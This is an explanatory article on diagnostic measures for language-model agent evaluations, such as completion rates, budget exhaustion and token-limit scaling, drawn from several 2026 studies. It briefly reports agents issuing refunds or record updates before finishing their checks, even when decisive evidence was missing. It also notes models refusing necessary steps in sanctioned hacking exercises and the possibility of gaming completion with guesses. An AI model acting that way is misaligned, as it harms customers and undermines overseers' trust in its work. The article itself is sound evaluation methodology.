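# Diagnostic metrics beyond headline scores in evaluating language model agents

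## What an agent evaluation records besides the score

A language model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work on a task step by step. The model receives an instruction, calls for an action such as a web search or a database query, receives the result, and continues until it delivers an answer or hits a limit. Developers and researchers evaluate agents on sets of tasks whose results they can check, and usually report one number, the headline score, which is the share of tasks solved.

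Diagnostic metrics are measures besides the score that an evaluator can compute from the same test, such as how many attempts ended without an answer, which parts of the answers were wrong, how the agent used its tools, and what the work cost. They help evaluators explain a score and decide what to fix. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes in its literature review that evaluations typically leave out how an agent reached its successes, such as how many conversation turns it needed.

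### Runs, transcripts and budgets

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from receiving the instruction to stopping. Papers also call it a trial, trajectory, rollout or episode. The model runs inside other software, called the scaffold or harness, which passes tool outputs to the model, enforces limits and prompts it to continue. In the survey *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) describes an agent as a foundation model coupled with this kind of execution loop.

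An agent evaluation measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and changing the scaffold can move the score by several points. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SafeActBench, which has 656 tasks in which an agent may have to issue a refund or update a record. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 57.5% of the tasks in a general-purpose scaffold and 63.0% in the scaffold associated with DeepSeek's models. GLM-5.2 did better in the general-purpose scaffold, solving 41.0% of the tasks there and 37.7% in its own scaffold, ZCode.

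Most runs have a budget that limits steps, tool calls, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Budgets differ widely. Lin and colleagues allowed 600 seconds per task. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, set a limit of 50 actions on one benchmark and 100 tool calls on another. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues gave agents 2.5 million tokens per run on 40 hacking exercises, with no limit on steps or time.

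During a run, the software logs the instruction, the model's messages, its tool calls and the tool outputs. This log is called the transcript. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. For example, a transcript may end with the agent's statement that it has booked a flight, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

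The success rate is the share of runs that pass the task's check. In *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 tasks, such as retrieving a patient's data or ordering a drug, in a simulated hospital records system. An agent built on the model GLM4-32B solved 71 of them, a success rate of 23.7%.

The success rate also depends on how runs and tasks are averaged. Lin and colleagues ran every task three times and averaged the three rates. For GLM-5.2 in ZCode, they report 37.7% if every task counts equally and 42.1% if each of the five task types does. The second figure is higher because the agent did best on the smallest type, where it only had to judge a proposed action without carrying anything out.

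### The measures and where they come from

ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* groups agent measures into success, efficiency, partial credit and quality of the path taken, and treats consistency and rule-following separately. The data that evaluation software stores can be grouped in a similar way, by the question each measure helps answer. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a convenient example because UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* documents every field of its logs. Names in code type are Inspect log fields.

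| Question | Measure | Definition | Part of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do runs end? | Completion rate | Share of all runs that deliver a valid final answer within the budget, right or wrong | `output`, read together with `limit` and `error` |
| | Budget exhaustion rate | Share of all runs that a limit stopped | `limit` |
| | Error rate | Share of all runs that a technical error stopped | `error` |
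| How much of the answer is right? | Accuracy given completion | Share of completed runs that are correct | `scores`, for completed runs only |
| | Per-field accuracy | Share of individual values in a structured answer that are correct | `output`, compared with `target` |
| | F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (share of given items that are right) and recall (share of required items found) | `output`, compared with `target` |
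| Which tools does the agent use, and how? | Tool call rate | Share of the model's messages that contain a tool call | `messages` |
| | Usage rate of a tool | Share of runs that call the tool at least once | `messages` |
| | Failed-call rate | Share of tool calls that return an error | Tool outputs in `messages` and `events` |
| What does a run cost? | Tokens, turns, time | Average per run | `model_usage`, `turn_count`, `working_time` |
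| Do results repeat? | pass@k | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds | `scores`, grouped by task `id` across repeats (`epoch`) |
| | pass^k | Chance that all k runs succeed | The same |
| Does the agent keep the rules? | Completion under Policy | Share of runs that succeed without breaking a rule | `scores`, plus a check of the actions in `messages` and `events` |

Many diagnostic metrics are counts, which are easier to automate than judgements about behaviour. When agents scored unexpectedly low on the hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues read some transcripts and found that the models had refused to take key steps, often saying they were too dangerous. They then searched all messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The usual remedy is an LLM judge, a language model that reads a transcript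 and labels it. Dubois and colleagues advise combining such judges with human checks.

How much a measure adds depends on the task. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied root cause analysis, in which an agent reads performance data from a web application built of many small services and has to name the service that failed and the type of failure. Across 375 failures, Qwen3.7-Plus, working only with a Python interpreter, ranked the right service first in 85.4% of cases and named the right failure type, out of five, in 41.4%. In 46.2% of runs, it got the service right and the type wrong. A score that required both would have been 39.2%, and a developer who saw only that score could not have known that the agent identified the service far more often than the failure type.

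In the same study, a tool usage rate helped explain a drop in accuracy. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, found the right service in 59.6% of cases with 18 tools for fetching and analysing data. When Luo and colleagues added six tools that suggest a diagnosis, its accuracy dropped to 45.7%. The model used any of the new tools in only 0.8% of runs, so bad suggestions were not the main cause. Luo and colleagues conclude that the longer list of tools disrupted the model's own search. Its runs grew from 10.1 to 11.7 steps on average and contained more malformed calls.

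The two measures of repetition diverge quickly as the number of runs grows. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that three in a row succeed is 0.75³, or 42%, while the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and each solves 40.

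| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, correct | 40 | 40 |
| Completed, wrong | 55 | 10 |
| Not completed | 5 | 50 |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Completion rate | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy given completion | 42% | 80% |

Write N for the number of runs, C for the completed ones and S for the successes. The success rate is S/N, and inserting C above and below the line changes nothing:

S/N = C/N × S/C

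The success rate equals the completion rate times the accuracy given completion. For A that is 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.40, and for B it is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

A almost always answers and is wrong more often than right. Finishing its five unfinished runs could raise it to at most 45 solved tasks, so a developer should start with the 55 wrong answers and find out which fields are wrong and whether the agent ever looked at the data it needed. B is right four times out of five when it answers. Correcting its ten wrong answers would raise it to 50 solved tasks, but finishing its unfinished runs could raise it to as many as 90, so the developer should start by finding out what stopped those runs. If they hit a limit, B needs a larger budget or has to submit sooner. If they ended in a crash or a malformed call, the fix may be in the scaffold.

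B's success rate probably wouldn't reach 80% if it finished every task, because the tasks on which it ran out of budget are likely harder than the ones it completed. Suppose it finishes the remaining 50 tasks and gets 15 of them right. Its success rate rises from 40% to 55%, but its accuracy given completion falls from 80% to 55%, which would look like a serious decline to anyone tracking only that metric.

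Some real agents behave like B. In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek models often exhausted their budget on a set of financial tasks and rarely submitted a final answer. The paper reports how often each happened alongside the number of tasks solved, so readers can see why it draws no strong ranking of models from those runs.

Multiplying the two rates gives the success rate only if every success is a completed run, and evaluation software does not guarantee that. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that when a run reaches its message limit in Inspect, the framework stops it and scores whatever output exists. Such a run will usually count as a failure, but if a coding agent repaired the program before reaching the limit, the tests will pass. If four of B's 50 unfinished runs had passed this way, its success rate would be 44%, while the product of the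 two rates would still be 40%. The evaluator would then have to report those four runs as a separate term.

### What the rate is a share of

An accuracy of 80% can be a share of all runs, of completed runs, or of runs in which the agent made a particular tool call. A paper has to state which, because accuracy can rise by one of these measures and fall by another.

Luo and colleagues include every case when they calculate accuracy. If an agent returns no valid diagnosis, they set the rank of the correct service to infinity, so the case counts as wrong. They also report the completion rate, which makes it possible to estimate how much of an improvement comes from finishing more cases. With only a Python interpreter, Qwen3-8B completed 77.7% of cases and found the right service in 14.8% of all cases. With six tools for fetching data, it completed 96.4% and found the right service in 29.3%. Dividing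 accuracy by completion rate shows that accuracy among completed cases rose from 19.0% to 30.4%. If only the completion rate had improved, overall accuracy would have reached 18.4%. So about 4 of the 14.5 points came from finishing more often, and the rest came from better answers.

Yang and colleagues also calculate completion and success rates over all tasks. A task counts as completed if the agent issues a closing command within its budget and without a fatal error, and as successful if the answer also matches the reference. They classify each task by how it ended: correct, incorrect, stopped by an invalid action, or stopped by the turn limit. In one of their results, accuracy on completed tasks rises while the agent gets worse.

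The agent built on GLM4-32B completed 195 of the 300 tasks and solved 71. When Yang and colleagues added ExpeL, an existing method that gives an agent a memory of earlier runs, it completed 150 and solved 62. The success rate fell from 23.7% to 20.7%, but the accuracy given completion rose from 36% to 41%. With ExpeL, 45 more runs ended without an answer, and accuracy given completion rose because the agent gave 36 fewer wrong answers and only 9 fewer right ones.

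The completion rate can mislead in the same way. With A-Mem, another memory method, the same agent's completion rate rose from 65% to 87%, but its success rate fell to 19.7%. An agent can complete every run by submitting any guess before the limit, which is one reason for developers to be careful when they use a measure as a reward, the number a model is trained to increase.

A measure that covers fewer runs can differ more from the score over all runs. Lin and colleagues included tasks in which the agent must look up the facts that justify an action and then take exactly one action. Their conditional action success measure covers only the runs in which the agent finished looking things up before it first tried to act. On this measure, GLM-5.2 in ZCode scored 97.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the general-purpose scaffold scored 83.3%. Over all runs on these tasks, however, DeepSeek scored higher,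 with 49.6% to GLM's 32.1%. GLM acted before it had finished looking things up in 66.9% of the runs in which it acted at all, and conditional action success excludes those runs. The 97.7% is still useful because it shows a developer that GLM rarely fails to carry out the action once it has looked up the facts.

The same paper reports a case where an error rate fell but the success rate did not improve. In the general-purpose scaffold, GLM acted prematurely in 46.3% of the runs where it attempted an action, a rate about 20 points lower than in ZCode. Yet its success rate on these tasks was 31.3%, slightly below the 32.1% in ZCode. GLM failed by not acting at all in 37% of runs in the general-purpose scaffold, compared with about 1% in ZCode, and the premature action rate does not count these failures.

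Token use needs the same scrutiny. Yang and colleagues average it over solved tasks only. By this measure, GLM4-32B used fewer tokens with ExpeL (4,117 per solved task instead of 4,763), although it solved fewer tasks and the figure leaves out the tokens spent on the 238 failures. Luo and colleagues average over all cases, which better indicates what a user would pay. Yang and colleagues warn of a related effect, that a method that solves few tasks tends to look steady in its number of turns because the tasks it solves are easy.

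Measures in a single paper can also use different units of counting. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports final answers per task but calls to nonexistent tools per attempted call. In a per-call rate, one run that repeats a bad call 50 times counts as much as 50 runs with one bad call each. Lin and colleagues avoid this by counting each run at most once in any measure.

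Evaluators may exclude some runs before calculating the success rate. Lin and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent used up its budget, but exclude runs cut short by a fault in the testing equipment. In *Beyond Memory*, exhausted budgets also count as failures, but equipment faults lead to a retry. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an Inspect option that scores runs halted by an error, so that they count in the results. Inspect's logs also contain a field called `completed_samples`, which counts runs that ended without an error. These can include runs that hit their token limit, so dividing the successes by this field does not yield the accuracy given completion.

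## Running out of steps: the PHREEQC chemistry benchmark

PHREEQC is an open-source program that simulates the chemistry of water. Researchers and environmental consultants use it to study problems such as groundwater pollution and the mineral deposits that clog geothermal wells. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) gave language model agents 200 questions to answer with this program and logged how many steps they took. Typical runs were about the same length for most of the models, but some of these models failed mainly by running out of steps and others by answering too soon.

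### The test

Each question describes a chemical scenario, asks for something the PHREEQC simulator can compute, such as the acidity of a solution, and offers four answers. Specialists in water chemistry wrote the questions from 21 scenarios. The agent must write an input file, run the simulator, find the relevant value in the output and save a file containing only the letter of its answer. It has at most 24 steps and four tools, which are for writing files, reading files, listing files and running the simulator. A missing or unreadable answer counts as wrong.

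The simulator's output can be very long, reaching 847,000 characters in one reference run, so Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of delivering it. In outline mode, the agent gets a list of the output's sections with their line numbers and has to request the lines it needs. In full-text mode, it gets the output itself, cut to 100,000 characters.

| Model | No tools | Outline mode | Full-text mode |
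|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

Zhang and colleagues also count the questions that a model got right without tools and wrong with them. In outline mode, GPT-5.1 gained 62 questions but lost 32 of the 78 it had answered correctly before. They attribute such losses to errors that tool use introduces, but it is at least as likely that many of the earlier answers were lucky. Always answering A would score 31.5% on this test, so a model that scores between 27% and 42% without tools is probably guessing much of the time and shouldn't be expected to keep its lucky answers. Consistent with this, GPT-5.1 with tools got 59% of the questions it had answered correctly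 without them, close to its 54% on all questions. For Sonnet the figures are 86.5% and 84%, and they differ by no more than eight points for any of the five models in this analysis, which excludes Gemini.

### Where the failures fall

The scaffold logs the start and end of each run, its steps, and every execution of the simulator. In outline mode, the median run took 7 or 8 steps for five of the six models and 24 for Gemini. The five models differ more when only failed runs are counted.

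| Model | Median steps, all runs | Median steps, failed runs | Failed runs that reached step 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 24 | 21 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 24 | 18 of 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 10 | 2 of 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 9 | 9 of 93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 7 | 0 of 92 |

(The failure counts differ by up to three from what the scores above imply, apparently because they predate a rerun of some questions.)

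When Opus and Sonnet fail, they have usually used up their remaining steps rewriting the input, rerunning the simulator and rereading the output. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 take about as many steps on questions they get wrong as on questions they get right. They make a mistake and answer without detecting it. A chemistry specialist who reviewed all 55 of GPT-5.4's errors found that in 33 of them the agent had confidently built the wrong simulation. In another 12, the right answer was in the output but the agent didn't use it.

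Zhang and colleagues conclude that a higher step limit might prevent some of the Opus and Sonnet failures, though it would use considerably more time and tokens, and that it would not help agents that stop after eight steps. Evaluators can test this by raising the limit, as the UK AI Security Institute did on seven benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 three more times on all 200 questions, which allows a comparison of accuracy by run length. It was right in 52% of the runs that took up to 11 steps and in 32% of the longer ones. All six runs that reached the limit were wrong. Hard questions probably take more steps, so this doesn't show that the extra steps lowered accuracy. For the other models, Zhang and colleagues kept step counts for individual questions only where the answer was wrong, so the same comparison isn't possible. We can't tell, for example, how often Opus reached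 step 24 and still got the question right.

### Answering and running on

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Opus had already answered when it ran out of steps. In their main discussion of failures, they write that Opus repeats simulations until the limit without committing to an answer. But in their conclusion and an appendix, they write that Opus and Sonnet reach the limit after committing to one.

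The count of submitted letters supports the second version, since Opus left a readable answer in all 200 runs and Sonnet in 199. Another table lists ten Opus failures under "no final", but that category also covers runs that hit the step limit. Saving the answer file evidently does not end a run, so those ten runs may well contain an answer.

The right fix depends on whether Opus had saved an answer. If it hadn't, a reminder at step 23 to submit its best guess would gain a few points. If it had saved a wrong letter, the later steps were checks that failed to correct it, and stopping earlier would save money without changing the score.

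Gemini's runs are easier to interpret.

| How Gemini's 200 runs ended | Outline mode | Full-text mode |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 47 | 94 |
| Wrong answer | 3 | 8 |
| Unreadable answer | 32 | 41 |
| Reached step 24 without answering | 117 | 57 |
| No end recorded | 1 | 0 |

Gemini completed 25% of runs in outline mode and 51% in full-text mode, while its accuracy on completed runs was 94% and 92% respectively. Almost all of the gain therefore came from finishing more runs. It finished more because navigating the output took fewer steps in full-text mode, with a median of two file-reading calls per question instead of nine. The questions it left unfinished in outline mode were apparently not much harder for it, since its accuracy fell only slightly when it completed twice as many.

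The unreadable answers may be the easiest problem to fix. If the 41 in full-text mode were right as often as the readable ones, correcting the answer format alone would raise the score from 47% to about 66%.

The scaffold also affects how runs end. Zhang and colleagues ran Sonnet on 50 of the questions in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, with limits of 20 turns and 600 seconds. It answered 30 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and left 10 unanswered, six at the turn limit and four at the time limit. In the scaffold built for the benchmark, it solved 40 of the same 50 in outline mode. Sonnet was right in 75% of the runs it completed in Claude Code, so the unanswered questions probably explain most of the gap.

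### Which event counts

An evaluator cannot calculate the budget exhaustion rate by subtracting the completion rate from 100%, because a run can produce an answer and still exhaust its budget, or do neither. In outline mode, Opus answered in 100% of its runs and exhausted its budget in at least 10.5% of them. GPT-5.1 left no readable answer in 17 runs, yet none of its failed runs reached the limit, so those 17 runs did neither.

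The evaluator also has to state what decides the score. Zhang and colleagues grade the answer file regardless of what ended the run, while Lin and colleagues count an exhausted budget as a failure. A run with the right letter in its file at step 24 would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Readers can apply either rule if the evaluator logs whether each run contains a valid answer and what stopped it.

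Sorting runs by how they end dates back at least to AgentBench, which Liu, Yu and colleagues published in 2023. AgentBench tested language models in eight environments, including a database and a web shop, and sorted runs into five classes: completed, context window full (the context window is the amount of text a model can process at once), invalid format, invalid action, and turn limit reached. The following classification covers agents that answer and then keep going, which such a scheme can't record because it gives each run only one label.

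| Ending | Sign in the log | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Answered and stopped | Valid answer, no limit reached | If the answer is wrong, look for a mistake in the work or an investigation that ended early |
| Answered and ran on | Valid answer, limit reached | End the run when the agent answers, or tell it when to stop checking |
| Never answered | No answer, limit reached | Make the data easier to read, ask for an answer before the limit, or raise the limit |
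| Error | Crash, or an answer the grader cannot read | Fix the scaffold or the answer format |
| Refusal | The agent declines the task or a necessary step | Check whether the refusal is appropriate; if not, reword the task or change the model |

Refusals are easy to misclassify. An agent that declines and stops may look like one that gave a wrong answer. One that refuses a key step but keeps working, as some did in Dubois and colleagues' hacking exercises, may run until it hits the limit. The first row also includes some odd cases, such as agents that answer without ever calling a tool.

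### Financial questions with 20 tool calls

*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports both rates for agents that answer financial questions from web searches and company filings. The agents could make up to 20 tool calls and had to submit their answer through a dedicated tool. Two models were tested in two scaffolds. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and the other divided the task into subtasks and could return to any of them. The counts below, out of 70 runs each, were calculated from the published rates.

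| Model and scaffold | Solved | Submitted an answer | Exhausted the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple loop | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, subtasks | 12 | 41 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, simple loop | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, subtasks | 2 | 12 | 58 |

In the second row, the last two numbers add up to 72, so at least two runs both submitted an answer and exhausted the budget. In the third row they add up to 37, so at least 33 DeepSeek runs ended without an answer before using all their calls. The study reports many tool and interface failures in DeepSeek's transcripts, which may explain these runs.

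Counting only solved tasks would make Gemini look far better at financial research. In the simple loop, accuracy given completion is higher for DeepSeek (one right answer out of two, against 16 out of 46 for Gemini), but two answers are far too few to support any comparison. The study treats DeepSeek's results as a check on coverage, not as evidence of how good the model could be, and its caution about ranking the models seems right.

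The study also used simple rules to label the cause of each failed run. The rules labeled all 68 of DeepSeek's failures in the subtask scaffold "other / unresolved" and none as an exhausted budget, although 58 of the 70 runs had exhausted their budget. The study warns that nobody has validated these labels by hand, and here the plain counts are more informative.

### Stopping too early

An exhaustion rate does not count an agent that stops after three steps with half the facts. To detect this, an evaluator needs to define what the agent should have found out before stopping. Lin and colleagues do this for every interactive task in SafeActBench by listing the facts the agent has to establish. Establishing them takes about six look-ups on average.

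In 175 of the tasks, the agent should investigate properly and then take no action. For instance, it might have to assess a request for a backdated refund when no proof of cancellation exists. Declining at once counts as a failure, even though it leaves every record untouched. Lin and colleagues measure how often agents stop before completing the investigation, as a share of all runs on these tasks. This rate ranges from 22% to 63% across ten combinations of model and scaffold. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed 36.6% of these runs and stopped early in 34.9%, so almost all of its failures came from investigating too little. The failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these failures from runs in which the agent took an action it should have avoided.

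On the 131 tasks that require exactly one action, the run ends once the agent has taken it, so the agent cannot act and then keep checking. Because success requires a completed investigation, the success rate on these tasks is a product of three factors, two of which come from Lin and colleagues' premature action rate and conditional action success:

success rate = share of runs that attempt an action × (1 − premature action rate) × conditional action success

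| Model and scaffold | Attempted an action | Of these, investigated first | Of these, succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 99% | 61% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 100% | 54% | 97% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general-purpose scaffold | 98% | 61% | 83% | 50% |
| GLM-5.2, general-purpose scaffold | 63% | 54% | 93% | 31% |

The first column is calculated from the others and is approximate because Lin and colleagues average each rate over three repetitions. All but a point or two of Opus 5's shortfall comes from acting too soon. GLM-5.2's failures to act lower the first factor, and DeepSeek's mistakes after a complete investigation lower the third.

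These rates depend on whether the listed facts are necessary. If some are not, a sensible agent that skips a redundant look-up will appear hasty. Lin and colleagues had two annotators independently reconstruct the requirements for 120 tasks. They agreed with each other on 93% of judgements about whether a fact was necessary, and on 87% about whether the agent had established it. A separate audit of 300 runs found only five in which reviewers disagreed with the automatic verdict on whether the evidence supported the action.

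Agents also acted prematurely when evidence was missing. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action tasks, and three agents still acted in 47% to 53% of the completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily for that exact record. Telling agents to look things up may not be enough if they act even when the look-up finds nothing.

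Lin and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a procedure in which the agent lists its open questions, chooses what to look up, and cites its evidence before submitting an action. On the single-action tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 52.7% to 74.0% and Opus 5's from 60.3% to 66.4%, while GLM-5.2's fell from 32.1% to 27.5% in its own scaffold. But on tasks with several interdependent actions, the procedure cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 64.4% to 32.6% and Opus 5's from 65.9% to 39.4%. It required agents to submit the whole sequence of actions before seeing any results.

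## Raising the token limit: the AI Security Institute's seven-benchmark study

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a higher step limit might let some of the failed chemistry runs succeed, but didn't test it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested the same idea on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave agents between 5 and 100 million tokens per run and recorded how many each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. The extra tokens helped a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

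### Long runs with many answers

The main experiment covered five benchmarks and six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of 23,880 runs. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with five runs per task, all with feedback. With this data, the study covers 12 models, though no benchmark covers more than ten.

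| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Carries out jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes the code of real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
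| HealthBench (hard subset) | Responds to medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Solves security puzzles to find a hidden string | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

Runs can reach such totals because the count includes input as well as output tokens, and the model processes its context again at every call. No model's context window could hold a whole run of this length. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, which is called context compaction.

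In the main experiment, an agent could submit up to 999 answers per run. In runs without feedback, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In runs with feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and ended the run after the first fully correct answer. After any submission that didn't end the run, the scaffold prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. The scaffold also ended the run if an LLM judge detected that the agent kept submitting the same answer.

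### How to read a cumulative success curve

Let kᵢ be the number of tokens that run i has used when it first reaches its best score, sᵢ. On a pass/fail benchmark, sᵢ is 1 if any submission in the run is correct and 0 otherwise. The cumulative success curve for N runs is

y(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · [kᵢ ≤ t]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. On a pass/fail benchmark, y(t) is the share of runs that have produced a correct answer by the time they have used t tokens.

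In an invented example, four runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three first succeed at 0.5 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. The curve stays at zero until 0.5 million tokens, where it rises to 25%, then rises to 50% at 3 million and 75% at 8 million. If the agents worked the same way under shorter limits, an evaluator would have reported 25% with a limit of 1 million tokens and 50% with a limit of 5 million.

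McFadyen and colleagues also measure how fast the curve is still rising at the limit L:

g = (y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of tokens. Dividing it by log₁₀ 2, about 0.30, converts it to points per tenfold increase. For the four runs, g is (75 − 50)/0.30, or 83 points. A success rate of 75% can't rise by 83 points, so g describes the slope at the limit and isn't a forecast. McFadyen and colleagues consider a curve to have plateaued when g is below 1 point.

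### How much the extra tokens added

To calculate gains, McFadyen and colleagues needed a typical token budget for each benchmark. When a published evaluation limited time or turns instead of tokens, they checked how many tokens their own runs had used when that limit would have applied. Where published budgets varied, they started from the highest.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared | Mean gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
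|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the other two to adjust for the different ranges. The ± figures are standard deviations across models and feedback conditions. On FrontierMath and HLE they are almost as large as the gains themselves, so the benefit varied greatly from model to model. FrontierMath also has only 12 tasks, so 11.7 points equals about 1.4 tasks.

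McFadyen and colleagues conclude that TerminalBench has little headroom beyond typical budgets, but their comparison covers less than half a doubling of the token budget. Scores rose more per tenfold increase on TerminalBench than on HLE, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any task in the benchmark. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably well above 1.3 points.

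AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* gives much larger figures for software. It reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. For maths and academic tasks, it reports an improvement of about 22%, with the limit for HLE raised to 5 million tokens.

The post doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but the study's figures suggest they are relative. HLE scores rose only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, so they can't have risen 22 points from 1 million onwards. FrontierMath scores rose 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. If the software figure is also relative, it is about 13 points, since both software benchmarks ended at around 66%. Most of that gain would come between 1 million tokens and the generous budgets from which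 McFadyen and colleagues started.

With feedback, a run stops at its first correct answer, so every run that exhausts its token budget is a failure. Apart from chance variation between runs, raising the limit further can therefore improve the success rate by at most the budget exhaustion rate. That rate was 13.2% on TerminalBench, 5.0% on FrontierMath, 4.2% on HLE and 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

On SWE-Bench Pro, then, a limit above 30 million tokens would be almost useless in this scaffold. Another 31% of the runs failed because the agent kept repeating an answer. To improve those runs, a developer would have to change the prompt, the tools or the rule that ends repetitive runs.

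### Long tasks and time horizons

On the Cyber CTFs, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's earlier post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

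The post suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this cost falls while more runs succeed, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone paying for solved tasks. An evaluator assessing danger may need a larger one, because a rare and expensive success still shows that the model can carry out the attack.

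The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget was raised from 10 to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues, whose data include a newer model, found plateaus for two of five models. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently lacked the skills to get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

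AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. In the July post, AISI estimates that the best models tested have a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

The difference is so large because tasks that take humans longer also take agents more tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and a set of software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to a five- to tenfold increase in tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The limit also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million.

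The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. When AISI published horizons at 2.5 million tokens, it warned that the longer estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It kept the low limit because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. A low limit can keep a test useful for comparing models while making its results a poor estimate of what the models can do.

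### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can outscore an older one by solving new tasks or by solving the same tasks in more of its runs. It may also need fewer tokens, which raises the score if the budget is tight. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach. Other studies define the word more broadly.
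- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens that successful runs need on those tasks.

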